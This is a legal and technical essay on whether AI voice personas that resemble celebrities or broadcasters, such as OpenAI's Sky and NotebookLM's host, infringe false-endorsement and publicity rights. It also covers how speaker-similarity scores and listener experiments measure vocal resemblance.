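Courts can discount evidence of actual confusion. In the Princess Diana case, ten customers testified that Franklin Mint's advertising had led them to think her estate or memorial fund was involved. The court called this evidence minimal because the company had sold Diana products to over 300,000 people. It refused to count three other customers because nothing in the advertising had caused their belief. They had assumed that the company had permission, one of them because it was large and reputable.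 An AI company could make the same argument about users who assume that any professional-sounding voice must be licensed. The argument is weaker against a user who recognized Johansson in Sky and then inferred a deal, because the voice caused that belief.

Marketing channels are weak evidence when a company launches a product to the whole internet. They mattered more in *Waits*, where Frito-Lay targeted radio listeners who overlapped with Waits's own audience. The care buyers take is more informative. Franklin Mint's customers were collectors who paid between $29.95 and $595, and the court expected them to look closely at what they bought. Somebody trying out a chatbot picks a voice in a few seconds and has little reason to investigate who recorded it, which favors the celebrity.

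To judge intent, courts ask whether the defendant meant to profit by confusing people. Sam Altman's offers to Johansson resemble the Diet Coke offer to Waits because both companies knew the star had said no. But Carter set out to imitate Waits, while the Sky actress says she used her natural voice.

In *Cairns* the court looked only at what Franklin Mint intended when it first put Diana on its products. A court that took the same approach to Sky would focus on the casting in 2023, which would help OpenAI. Johansson would reply that the launch in May 2024, with Altman's "her" post, was a new use of the voice. The launch is her stronger argument here, as it would be in England.

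The last factor, expansion, is whether the celebrity and the company may end up selling similar things. It would once have mattered little in an actor's case, but it matters more now that some stars license AI versions of their voices.

When someone other than the celebrity sues, courts also consider how strongly the public associates the likeness with the claimant, according to The IP Law Blog's *Bob Marley and Federal False Endorsement Claims* (2015). This factor did the most damage to the case brought by Diana's estate. Merchants had sold Diana souvenirs since about 1981, she had done nothing to stop them, and one collector owned nearly 2,500 items. The court concluded that buyers could no longer tell from her picture who had approved a product. Similarly, if unlicensed imitations of a singer's voice become common and she doesn't object, listeners may stop taking her voice as a sign of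 her approval.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

All these factors belong to the second step, but Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, lost their false endorsement claim at the first step.

The actors Lehrman and Sage say in their complaint that anonymous buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired them to record scripts. The buyer who paid Lehrman $1,200 promised to use the recordings for "research purposes only". The buyer who paid Sage $400 told her the recordings were of test scripts and would stay inside the company. Both buyers worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software. Lovo made voice clones of the two actors and offered them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman.

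Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case, and Oetken ruled on July 10, 2025, taking the facts in the complaint as true. He rejected Lovo's argument that the Lanham Act can't protect a voice, because courts already protected images and personas and he saw no basis for excluding voices. Another federal appeals court had allowed a claim over altered recordings of a famous sports broadcaster's voice in a documentary about a football video game. It also didn't matter that Lehrman and Sage weren't celebrities, since they had alleged that people in their business knew their voices.

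The voice actors lost because their voices were the service they sold. Clients paid them for narration, and Judge Oetken held that the Lanham Act protects a voice only to the extent that it serves mainly to identify where something comes from.

Oetken relied on an older case in which Babe Ruth's daughters sued a publisher for putting photographs of him in a baseball calendar. They lost, even though everyone recognized Ruth, because the photographs showed what was in the calendar and did not indicate who had made or sponsored it. Oetken thought Lehrman's voice was likewise part of the content of Lovo's recordings, so he never considered whether anyone was likely to be confused.

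Oetken worried mainly about newcomers. Because the Act doesn't require intent or even an exact match, Lehrman might be able to sue a young actor just for working with a voice that happens to sound like his. The worry is valid, and the Sky actress could face such a suit. But a court could also protect the newcomer at the second step, because an actor who works under his own name is hardly suggesting that Lehrman approves of him.

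The ruling is also less secure than it may look. Oetken acknowledged that Lovo had barely developed the argument on which it won, and the actors had not alleged facts, such as advertising spending or consumer studies, that would show the public treats their voices as brands. A claimant who alleged such facts might get further. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, had quibbles with the opinion but was glad that it gave reasons. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, she observes that courts increasingly require "use as a mark", mostly without discussing how that requirement serves the purposes of trademark law.

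The actors' main state claims survived:

- **Breach of contract**, because the Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings.
- **Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law**, which forbid the use of a person's voice for advertising or trade without consent. The invented names did not save Lovo.
- **Sections 349 and 350 of New York's General Business Law**, on deceptive practices and false advertising, because Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in voices that it plausibly had no right to sell.

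A false advertising claim under the Lanham Act, based on the same promise about commercial rights, failed. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, by Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami of Skadden, explains that the federal provision covers only misstatements about a product's nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin, while the New York law has no such limit. One federal copyright claim over Lovo's use of Sage's actual recordings in its marketing also survived.

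After the ruling, the actors filed a second amended complaint. In September 2025, Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the complaint's sixth claim in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, so Oetken's distinction between a voice as a mark and a voice as a product would become binding only if an appeals court adopted it.

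### When the voice is both product and advertisement

That distinction is harder to apply to an AI assistant, because the company both sells the voice and uses it to attract customers. Lovo did both, using its Kyle Snow voice in advertisements on its website and on YouTube. Levi and colleagues summarize the ruling as covering a clone that nobody used to endorse or promote a product. That can't be the whole explanation, since Oetken let the New York claim proceed partly because Lovo had plausibly used the voices for promotion. A better explanation is that the Kyle Snow voice in Lovo's advertisements was a sample of the product. The court in *Cairns* similarly thought that advertisements for Diana plates were bound to show Diana.

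OpenAI could also call its May 13, 2024, demonstration a free sample, since people heard the voice they would get. But ChatGPT's users mostly want answers, not a narrator, and Sky was one of five voices they could choose or ignore.

If Lovo had used an equally pleasant voice that nobody knew, most of its subscribers would have lost nothing, because they wanted a good narrator and didn't care about Lehrman. The same replacement in Frito-Lay's Doritos commercial would have left the chips tasting the same, but the commercial would have lost whatever Waits's apparent approval added. Sky is closer to the Doritos commercial. The assistant would have worked equally well with another voice, but the launch would have lost much of its echo of *Her*.

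A court that followed *Lehrman* might therefore treat Sky as part of the product when the voice read out answers in the app, but as a possible false endorsement when OpenAI used it to launch GPT-4o. NotebookLM's podcast host is closer to Kyle Snow, so a federal claim would be difficult for Greene, who sued under California law.

The distinction works worst for a persona whose whole appeal is the celebrity. For example, a companion app might offer conversations with an unlicensed imitation of a film star, whose voice is the only reason anyone would want the app. By the reasoning of the Babe Ruth case, her voice is the content of the app, so the most blatant copying might escape the federal claim. The Ninth Circuit has been more generous to claimants. It upheld a jury's verdict against companies that sold T-shirts with Bob Marley's picture, even though the picture was the reason to buy the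 shirt. Fross Zelnick reports that the court found enough evidence that consumers would be confused about who had sponsored or approved the shirts. The film star would thus have a fair chance in California if users believed she had approved the app. In New York she would be safer relying on the Civil Rights Law.

Users can form the same false belief whether they hear a voice in an advertisement or in the product. If a judge dismisses a claim because the voice was the product, the judge does not consider what users believed, so the company's win does not show that its persona did not mislead anyone.

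### The free-speech defence

A company might also argue that the First Amendment protects its persona. The actress Ginger Rogers sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, about two dancers who used to imitate her and Fred Astaire, and lost in 1989. *False Endorsement or First Amendment?*, a 2004 law review comment by Beser, explains the test from that case, *Rogers v. Grimaldi*. An artistic work may use a celebrity's name if the name has some artistic relevance to the work and doesn't explicitly mislead people about its source. The Supreme Court narrowed this defence in 2023 in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products*, a case about a dog toy that looked like a whiskey bottle. A company can no longer use the *Rogers* test if it has used someone else's mark as a mark for its own goods. An AI company that gives its assistant a star's name and a voice like hers is branding a product, so the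 defence would probably fail. A studio that puts an AI parody of the star into a satirical video game has a much better case, even if it charges for the game, as long as it doesn't claim that she took part. If the studio then used the same character to sell headphones, it would be in roughly the same position as Frito-Lay.

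## When imitating someone is unlawful without any confusion

A company that misled nobody has a good defense against claims of passing off and false endorsement. It may still be liable under the right of publicity, which protects a person's control over their identity. Suppose an app launched with a voice that everybody thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson's, and a large notice said that the voice wasn't hers and that she had nothing to do with the app. Users who read the notice wouldn't be misled, but the company would still have used her fame to attract them without asking or paying her.

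The United States has no general federal right of publicity, and state laws differ on whom they protect and from what. California's law matters most for AI personas because OpenAI and Google are headquartered there and the leading cases on imitation apply it.

### Bette Midler's voice

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Midler v. Ford Motor Company* (1988). The commercials used popular songs of the 1970s. The agency wanted the original singers and hired sound-alikes in the ten cases where it couldn't get them. It had the copyright owner's permission to use "Do You Want to Dance", but Bette Midler didn't do commercials, so it hired her former backup singer, Ula Hedwig. Company officials conceded at trial that Hedwig had instructions to imitate Midler, the Los Angeles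 Times (1992) reported.

The first judge to hear the case threw it out, finding no legal principle that prevented the imitation of Midler's voice. Until then, according to the law firm McPherson LLP, Californians could recover only for misuse of their name or likeness. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Noonan asked why the agency would have approached Midler, and then told a sound-alike to copy her, if her voice had no value to the agency. He concluded that the agency had taken part of her identity, which was worth whatever the market would have paid her to sing the commercial herself.

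Noonan held narrowly that an advertiser commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Some listeners, including friends of Hedwig's, had thought they were hearing Midler, but Noonan did not make their mistake part of the test.

An AI company could contest several of these conditions. David Greene is a broadcaster rather than a singer, but that probably doesn't matter, since a broadcaster's voice is just as much a part of his identity. The requirement that the voice be widely known excludes more people, including most working voice actors, whose voices their clients would recognize but the public wouldn't. Deliberate imitation is often the hardest condition to prove, because the evidence is usually in the company's own files.

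Midler recovered nothing from Ford. In October 1989 a judge dismissed her claim against the carmaker for lack of evidence but let her claim against the agency go on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bette Midler Loses Ford Sound-Alike Lawsuit* (1989). A jury then ordered the agency to pay her $400,000. An AI company that buys a finished voice from a supplier might likewise escape liability if nobody can show that it knew about the imitation.

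### The statute and the common law

California has two rights of publicity, and Midler won under only one. Section 3344 of the state's Civil Code forbids anyone to knowingly use another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising without consent. WIPO's *Can Distinctiveness of Musical Indentity be Protected under U.S. Law?* (2007) explains that Midler's claim under this section failed because the voice in the commercial was not her own. Her voice didn't count as a "likeness" either, because Noonan read that word to mean a visual image. She won under the common law, which judges had developed and which protects a person's identity more generally. The legislature had expressly left other remedies in place when it passed the statute.

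The statute is still worth using for those it covers. A winning plaintiff can recover at least $750 even if she can't prove any loss, plus the defendant's profits from the use. The loser also pays the winner's attorney's fees, so a weak claim can be expensive.

It is unclear how the statute applies to a synthetic voice. Noonan could easily say whose voice was in the commercial because Hedwig had sung it, but no person speaks an AI host's words. If Google built its host from Greene's recordings, he can argue that users are hearing his actual voice in processed form. Judge Oetken allowed the *Lehrman* actors to pursue a similar claim over their voice clones under New York's statute. If Google used only another actor's recordings, Greene's statutory claim would probably fail for the same reason as Midler's, and he would have to prove deliberate imitation under the common law.

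### Vanna White and the robot

The common-law right extends well beyond voices. In the early 1990s the Ninth Circuit applied it to an advertisement for Samsung electronics. The advertisement showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show on which Vanna White turned the letters. The caption, "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D.", was part of the campaign's joke that Samsung's products would still be in use in twenty years. The advertisement did not name White, and she had not agreed to it.

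In 1992 a three-judge panel held, with one judge dissenting, that White could take her common-law claim to a jury. The panel thought a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under the statute. But the majority worried that a fixed list of protected features would let a "clever advertising strategist" evoke a celebrity without using anything on the list, so it protected her identity however the advertiser evoked it. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

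When the full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1993), Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, and two colleagues joined him. He complained that it was now unlawful for advertisers "to remind the public of a celebrity". The joke depended on the robot not being White, and he thought nobody could have believed it was her.

Kozinski also argued that the robot's appearance didn't identify White at all, since millions of blond women wear similar dresses and jewelry. He thought only the game board brought her to mind, and that it would have done so even if the robot had been a monkey in a wig and gown. In his view the majority had given her a right in "what she does for a living". He added that creators always borrow from earlier work. A novelist, for example, may write about an idealistic prosecutor on trial for a crime he didn't commit, even if readers are reminded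 of *Presumed Innocent*.

Samsung got its joke from White's fame, so she had some claim to be paid. But Kozinski was right about the game board, and his objection is a serious one for AI personas, many of which evoke a role more than a person. If Johansson could stop every company from selling a warm, witty talking computer, she would control a part that Spike Jonze wrote. Sky evoked more than the role, though, since its voice reminded at least one user of Johansson well before the launch.

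A license from the film's owners might not protect the company either. Two actors from the sitcom *Cheers* sued over robots in airport bars that resembled the characters they had played. The company behind the bars had licensed the characters from the studio, but in 1997 the Ninth Circuit still let the actors go to trial because the robots might also resemble the actors themselves, and Kozinski again dissented.

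Judges elsewhere have been less willing to follow the *White* majority. In a 1996 case about parody baseball cards, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit disagreed with the result in *White* for the reasons the dissenting judges had given. A company that only hints at a celebrity therefore takes a greater legal risk in California than in some other states.

### Greene v. Google

Greene first heard about NotebookLM in the fall of 2024, when a former colleague emailed to ask if he had licensed his voice to Google. The colleague guessed he was "probably the 148th person to ask" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Greene listened, thought he could hear his own verbal tics, and was "completely freaked out", TheWrap reports.

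Greene's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a California state court on January 23, accuses Google of training on his recordings and of deliberately making the host sound like him. His lawyers infer the training from his fame, the closeness of the match and Google's ability to capture broadcasts. They also say his voice and mannerisms could not be in the product unless they had been in the training data.

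That last argument is weak. Two people can sound alike by nature, as the casting evidence on Sky suggests, and an actor can imitate a broadcaster without giving an engineer any recordings of him. The complaint also relies on a forensic comparison of the voices, but Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice* reports a result that is far from conclusive. The accusation of deliberate imitation is the safer part of Greene's case because it doesn't depend on any of this.

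If Google used a paid actor, as it says, that would largely defeat the claim that the host is a clone of Greene, but not the common-law claim, because Young & Rubicam had also paid a professional. Greene would then need to know what Google asked the actor to do, and whether anyone at the company had Greene in mind when choosing the actor.

On March 2 Google moved the case to federal court and reserved all its defenses (Google, 2026). It argued that Greene's complaint was really about the copying of his radio and podcast recordings, and that federal copyright law displaces such state claims. If this argument had succeeded, it would have helped Google a great deal, because Greene would have had to prove actual copying. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds themselves, and US law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates them. Greene also may not own the copyright in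 programs he made for NPR.

Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court on July 23. Google had focused on NotebookLM's inputs, the recordings it allegedly copied. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), Breyer found that all four of Greene's claims were mainly about the output, a voice that allegedly sounds like Greene's. He held that a claim to the voice itself falls outside copyright's subject matter, because copyright covers a particular recorded performance and a voice is not fixed in any recording.

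Breyer contrasted Greene's claims with two that copyright law displaced. In *Laws v. Sony Music*, the singer Debra Laws objected to the use of a sample from one of her recordings. In *Fleet v. CBS*, actors objected to the distribution of a film they had performed in. Greene doesn't allege that NotebookLM plays his old broadcasts. Breyer noted that copyright law would displace any part of Greene's unfair competition claim that rested on copying alone.

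Google also argued that *Midler* was different because a human had imitated the voice. Breyer replied that the holding concerned voice imitation in general. He described Greene's claims as "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

Future claimants will quote that sentence, but Breyer was only deciding which court should hear the case. Federal judges resolve doubts about jurisdiction in favor of sending a case back to state court, and Google had the burden of showing that this one belonged in federal court. He did not consider Google's separate argument that the complaint fails under state law, or whether the host sounds like Greene. His order is little guide to how a jury would treat the evidence. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Greene v. Google LLC*, also notes that plaintiffs may choose which claims to bring. A performer who wants to stay in state court can therefore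 sue over the resemblance without making a claim about the copying.

The case survived again in October 2026, when the state court overruled Google's demurrer, as Coats reported. No court has decided that Google used Greene's recordings, imitated him or owes him anything. The most important evidence is the actor's original recordings and the instructions he received. Google should win if they show that the actor naturally sounds like the host and that nobody at Google mentioned Greene. But if they show that someone asked for a voice like Greene's, having paid the actor won't be a defense.

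### Other disputes over AI imitations

Musicians have brought a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, a company whose app generates songs. According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), the musicians rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. They object that users can type in an artist's name and get music that evokes the artist. Suno replies that the prompt is the user's act, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres, and that nobody owns a style.

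The musicians also claim that a newer Suno model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music, still imitates named artists. This part of the case may test whether licensing the training data protects a company whose output evokes someone who licensed nothing. On November 25, 2026, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the musicians had just replaced their complaint with a longer one, so the merits remain undecided.

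Japanese courts have recognized publicity rights in names and portraits since 2012. On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court extended the principle to voices, stating that using a voice without permission to profit from its commercial appeal can infringe the speaker's rights. An anime voice actor had sued TikTok's operator over more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice. He lost because the videos he wanted removed were already gone. The decision is a less certain guide to sound-alikes because it concerned a clone.

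### How replica laws treat a sound-alike

Several legislatures have responded to AI with rules on digital replicas. Tennessee, New York, the Danish government and the sponsors of a bill in the US Congress have mostly defined a replica by which person listeners recognize in it, rather than by whose recordings were used to make it.

| Law or proposal | Status | Voices it covers | A voice made without the person's recordings |
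|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | A sound that is readily identifiable with a particular person, real or simulated | Covered |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | In force since 2021, for deceased performers | In its 2021 form, a computer-generated performance realistic enough to pass for the performer's own | Covered if realistic enough |
| New York's law on replica contracts | In force since January 2025 | A digital simulation that a layperson couldn't readily tell from the real voice | Covered only where a performer has a contract |
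| NO FAKES Act | US bill, reintroduced in April 2025 | A highly realistic computer-generated voice that is readily identifiable as a person's | Probably covered |
| Danish copyright amendment | Government proposal from 2025 | A realistic digital imitation of a person's voice or appearance | Probably covered |

The NO FAKES Act and the Danish amendment were still proposals in 2025, and their status may have changed since. If Congress doesn't pass the NO FAKES Act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

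The Tennessee act defines a voice to include a simulation, so a singer there doesn't have to prove that the sound came from her or her recordings, as Midler would have had to under California's statute. The act also makes a company liable for offering a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. This rule probably covers an app that sells imitations of named singers but not NotebookLM, which makes podcasts from documents.

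New York's newer rules would do little for a living star in Johansson's position. Section 50-f protects performers only after they die. The law on replica contracts covers performers who sign away the right to replicate them, and it voids certain vague terms if the performer had no lawyer or union. That law might help the actress who recorded Sky, but Johansson had no contract with OpenAI. She would have to rely on New York's older privacy statute, which the *Lehrman* actors used.

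The NO FAKES bill comes closest to ruling out disclaimers as a defence. Under the 2025 text, a company could not escape liability by telling the public that a replica was unauthorized. The bill covers only computer-generated voices, so Hedwig's performance for Ford would fall outside it. A synthetic voice built from Hedwig's recordings could be covered if people readily identified it as Midler's.

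The Danish proposal would protect ordinary people as well as performers, with exceptions for satire and parody. It would cover more people than *Midler*, since someone unknown outside her town could object to a realistic imitation. But the word "imitation" suggests that the voice must be modeled on her in some way, so a company could argue that a chance resemblance is not an imitation.

None of these texts clearly covers two people who sound alike. If the test is whether listeners recognize the voice, both Johansson and the actress who recorded Sky could say it was theirs.

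### An actress who uses her natural voice

The Sky actress has a strong argument for being allowed to sell her own voice. She did not choose to sound like Johansson and can't easily stop. If a rule barred companies from using any voice that listeners associate with a star, she would lose work even though she had copied no one. Such a rule could also be arbitrary. An actress might record audiobooks for twenty years before a newcomer with a similar voice became famous, and it would be absurd if the newcomer's success put her out of business.

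If the right of publicity exists because people should control the commercial use of their identities, an unknown actress should be able to license her voice just as a famous one can.

The Sky actress can also appeal to free speech, although US courts protect advertising less than other expression. California judges usually ask whether an artist has transformed the celebrity's likeness into something of his own. In 2001 the state's supreme court held that an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges had not done so. A close copy of a star's voice would probably fail too. But the test fits the Sky actress badly, because she did not start from Johansson's voice and so had nothing to transform.

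But a complete defence for natural voices would be very easy to abuse. A company that wanted a particular star could audition thousands of actors until it found one who already sounded like her without coaching. *Midler* would then apply only if the company failed to find one and had an actor imitate her instead. With synthetic voices, the company doesn't need an actor at all. It can generate thousands of voices, keep the one most like the star and call the resemblance an accident, and a court could stop it without putting any actress out of work.

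In the 1980s Christian Dior ran an advertisement featuring Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked very much like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Onassis sued in New York and won an injunction. The judge accepted that Reynolds could earn money from her own face at parties, on television and in drama, but not in advertisements that misled people. The ruling depended on the advertisement being misleading, so it doesn't settle cases where everyone knows the person is a double. It does show that a court can restrict how a company uses a resemblance without stopping the double from working.

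Under the fairest rule, liability would depend on the company's choices. Choosing an actress because she sounds like a star should count as deliberate imitation, even if she uses her natural voice, since the company wants what Young & Rubicam wanted from Hedwig, a voice like the star's. The evidence might be a casting brief that names the star, an earlier offer to the star, or recordings of the star that the casting team used for comparison. If the company chose the actress for other reasons, it should be free to use her voice until it starts to exploit the resemblance.

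By this rule, OpenAI's casting of Sky in 2023 looks lawful on the published evidence. The launch in May 2024 is harder to defend. If Altman's "her" post used the resemblance to promote the product, Johansson should be able to recover a fee for that promotion, but not to have the voice of the actress who played Sky permanently removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI paused the voice after hearing from Johansson's lawyers, which may have given her more than a court would have ordered.

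A company may also learn about a resemblance only after launch, when users joke about it or the star's lawyers write. Some replica laws make liability depend partly on what the company knows, so a letter from the star could be enough to expose it to liability. That makes sense if the voice is a clone of the star's, because the company can check whose recordings it used and withdraw the voice. It makes less sense if the voice is another woman's natural one, since a famous actress could then end a stranger's contract just by writing to her employer.

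## Measuring how much a persona resembles someone

The jurors in Tom Waits's case compared the voices by ear. In the disputes over Sky and NotebookLM, people have also used speaker-recognition software, which engineers developed for jobs such as verifying the identity of bank callers. The software produces a number that looks precise and is easy to misread.

### How software compares two voices

The software works in four steps:

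1. It cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different frequencies.
2. A neural network condenses all the slices into one list of numbers, called a vector. A widely used network called TitaNet produces 192 numbers, however long the recording is.
3. The software makes a second vector from the other recording in the same way.
4. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It multiplies each number in one vector by the matching number in the other, adds up the results, and divides the total by the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together.

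The answer, called a similarity score, lies between -1 and 1. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of the paired numbers add up to 24 and each vector has a length of 5, so the score is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, -3), the score is 0. If you think of the vectors as arrows, the score depends on the angle between them.

The network learns from thousands of people's recordings, each labeled with the speaker's name. Engineers adjust it until its arrows point in nearly the same direction for recordings of the same person and in different directions for recordings of different people.

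A score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the speaker is the same. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) notes that the exact values can depend on how the software extracts the vectors, so an analyst has to check what scores the same tool gives to two genuine recordings of one person and to recordings of two people who sound alike.

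### What affects the score

The score also depends on things unrelated to who is speaking. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tested seven tools on recordings of 42 English speakers. When they split each person's recordings into two groups at random, the tools had an error rate of about 50%, which is no better than chance and is the right result when both groups come from the same person. When they put the short recordings in one group and the long ones in the other, the error rate fell to between 30% and 39%, so the tools were partly distinguishing the recordings by length.

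Moderate background noise had a similar or larger effect, depending on the tool. Changing the balance of bass and treble made one tool almost always treat a person as somebody else, though a human listener would still have heard the same speaker. Restoring the balance solved most of this problem. These errors make one person seem like two, so a low score between a film soundtrack and a phone app is weak evidence that the speakers differ.

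Cloned voices are even harder to compare. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that a forensic system's error rate rose from 6% with genuine recordings to 20% when one of the two recordings was a clone.

The tools also fail to measure much of what people mean by someone's way of speaking. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the vectors mainly capture pitch and timbre (the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note). The vectors contain little information about how fast someone talks, how long they draw out their vowels or how much their pitch varies. An actor could perfectly copy the verbal tics that David Greene heard in NotebookLM's host and barely change the score.

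Many analysts report a rank instead of a raw score, and a person's rank depends on who else is in the comparison pool. An American woman in her thirties will rank higher for similarity to a young American voice if the pool includes many older or British women. The fairest pool for a persona is people of the same sex and line of work, with a similar age and accent.

### The analysis of Sky

At NPR's request, a speech lab at Arizona State University compared the Sky voice from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Connecticut Public reported that Scarlett Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were. The lab used several AI models, which often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as closer than Johansson's.

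The top 2% of 600 actresses is 12 people, so about a dozen were at least as close to Sky as Johansson was. If OpenAI had approached another of them instead, her lawyers could have cited a similar figure. Any voice has 12 closest matches in a pool of 600, so it isn't surprising that Sky resembled some well-known actresses.

It is more surprising that one of them was the actress Sam Altman had tried to hire. If OpenAI had picked a voice at random, the chance of Johansson ranking this high would have been about 1 in 50, but its casting brief probably made a resemblance to her more likely. So the rank is some evidence that somebody at OpenAI wanted a voice like hers, but a coincidence is quite believable.

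The lab also found that Sky was slightly higher in pitch and Johansson slightly breathier. Sky was more expressive than Johansson was in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is when she speaks normally. In expressiveness, Sky was therefore closer to the character Samantha than to the actress off screen, which matters when judging whose identity it evoked. The lab estimated that the two voices came from vocal tracts of identical length, but many women presumably share that length.

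DeepMedia, which sells deepfake detection, found no evidence of a match between Sky and Johansson, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match*. This is compatible with the Arizona State result, because DeepMedia tested whether the voices belonged to one person, while the 98% figure is from a comparison of Johansson with other actresses. Both results count against the theory that Sky was a clone of Johansson, since a good clone should have matched her more closely than it matched Hathaway. But a sound-alike that fails an identity test can still remind many people of a star.

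### The score in Greene's complaint

Greene consulted a company that searches the internet for deepfakes and impersonations. According to his complaint, *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), the company's tests gave a "confidence rating" of 53% to 60% that Google had trained its software on his voice. The scale runs from -100% to 100%, and the company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

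These percentages are similarity scores, not probabilities. An exhibit to the complaint lists the underlying results from four models, including TitaNet, as scores between 0.53 and about 0.6, which the company seems to have multiplied by 100. The company also set the cut-off of 50, and a court would want to know how often two different men score above it.

As a control, the company compared the male host with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity, which is useful evidence that the host doesn't simply have a public radio voice. But the exhibit lists only four other men, far too few to show how unusual Greene's score is. Even if one man in ten would score as high as Greene, a random sample of four would include no such man about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The exhibit also compares two recordings of one of the four, A Martínez, with Greene. They scored 0.24 and 0.34,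 so two different men can score well above zero.

Different people's voices can score much higher if someone looks for a good match. For a listening experiment, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used TitaNet to find the most similar other voice for each of 220 speakers. These pairs scored 0.6 on average, the same as Greene and the AI host. The comparison is rough because the speakers in each pair read the same sentence, which may have raised their scores. Still, if an ordinary person can have a match that scores 0.6 among 220 strangers, some professional voice actors would probably score that high against Greene.

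The company's chief executive nevertheless gave a "confident opinion" that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. The score alone can't support this, because it measures only similarity in the finished audio, and an imitator or a natural sound-alike could have produced the same score. A low score wouldn't rule out training on Greene's voice either, since Google could have trained on thousands of broadcasters, Greene included, and produced a host who sounds like none of them.

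The company compared Greene with the host because listeners had already noticed a likeness, so a fairly high score was to be expected, whatever caused the likeness. The score mostly confirms that the likeness they heard was real.

A better analysis would compare the host with several hundred male American broadcasters and voice actors, and with the actor Google says it paid. It would also include test clones made from Greene's recordings, to show what a real clone of him scores. Google's account would look much stronger if the clones and the paid actor both scored 0.85 and Greene scored 0.6, and much weaker if the actor scored lower than Greene.

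### What listeners hear

Similarity scores from software matter to a claim about deception only if they reflect what people hear. Researchers have recently tested on a large scale whether they do.

In the identity experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 304 people each heard 40 pairs of clips and judged whether one person had spoken both. The clips were recordings of the 220 strangers or clones of their voices, which the researchers had made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. The listeners did not know that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the other clip's speaker, the median listener answered "same" for 83% of the pairs. For the near-doubles whom TitaNet had matched, the median was 11%.

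The last figure is unfavorable to Greene, because a pair of voices with an average score of 0.6 rarely fooled anyone who heard them one after the other. But NotebookLM's users compare the host with a memory of Greene, which is harder, and they are usually thinking about what the host is saying. Barrington and colleagues told their listeners to concentrate only on who was talking, according to the instructions printed in their 2024 preprint. The researchers warned that less attentive people may be easier to fool.

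Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a much larger experiment with the voices of 100 American public figures, in which 1,290 listeners made 124,876 judgments about pairs of clips. Listeners heard two different people in 41% of answers when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, and in 31% when both clips were real and came from different recordings of one person. The clones were therefore only about 10 percentage points worse than real clips. The 41% looks far worse for cloning than Barrington and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different kinds of recordings. Tang and Groh took their real clips from interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice varies a good deal, whereas Barrington's speakers all recorded themselves through one web application, answering a set list of prompts.

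Listeners also made the opposite mistake. In 26% of answers about real recordings of two different people, they said the voices belonged to the same person. Tang and Groh had matched these pairs for sex, age group and accent or ethnic background, but had not looked for sound-alikes. A fair number of ordinary listeners, then, will say that two voices are the same even when they are only modestly alike.

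Tang and Groh also compared eleven models with the listeners, including TitaNet and others from the families named in Greene's exhibit. After allowing for chance variation between listeners, the best model explained 61% of the differences in how often people heard the same speaker. It made errors on 12% of pairs when identifying who was really speaking. Several other models had error rates below 2% but predicted listeners' answers no better, so a model can be excellent at telling speakers apart and only mediocre at predicting what people hear. The models also tended to overstate the likeness of synthetic voices. At high scores, people answered "same" less often for clones and blended voices than results for real recordings would predict. An expert who tells a jury how alike an AI host and a broadcaster sound should therefore not rely on a scale based on human speech.

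Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked British listeners to label voices as human or AI-generated. The listeners labeled clones as human 58% of the time and real recordings 62% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So users can't reliably tell from the sound of a cloned voice that the person they recognize isn't there.

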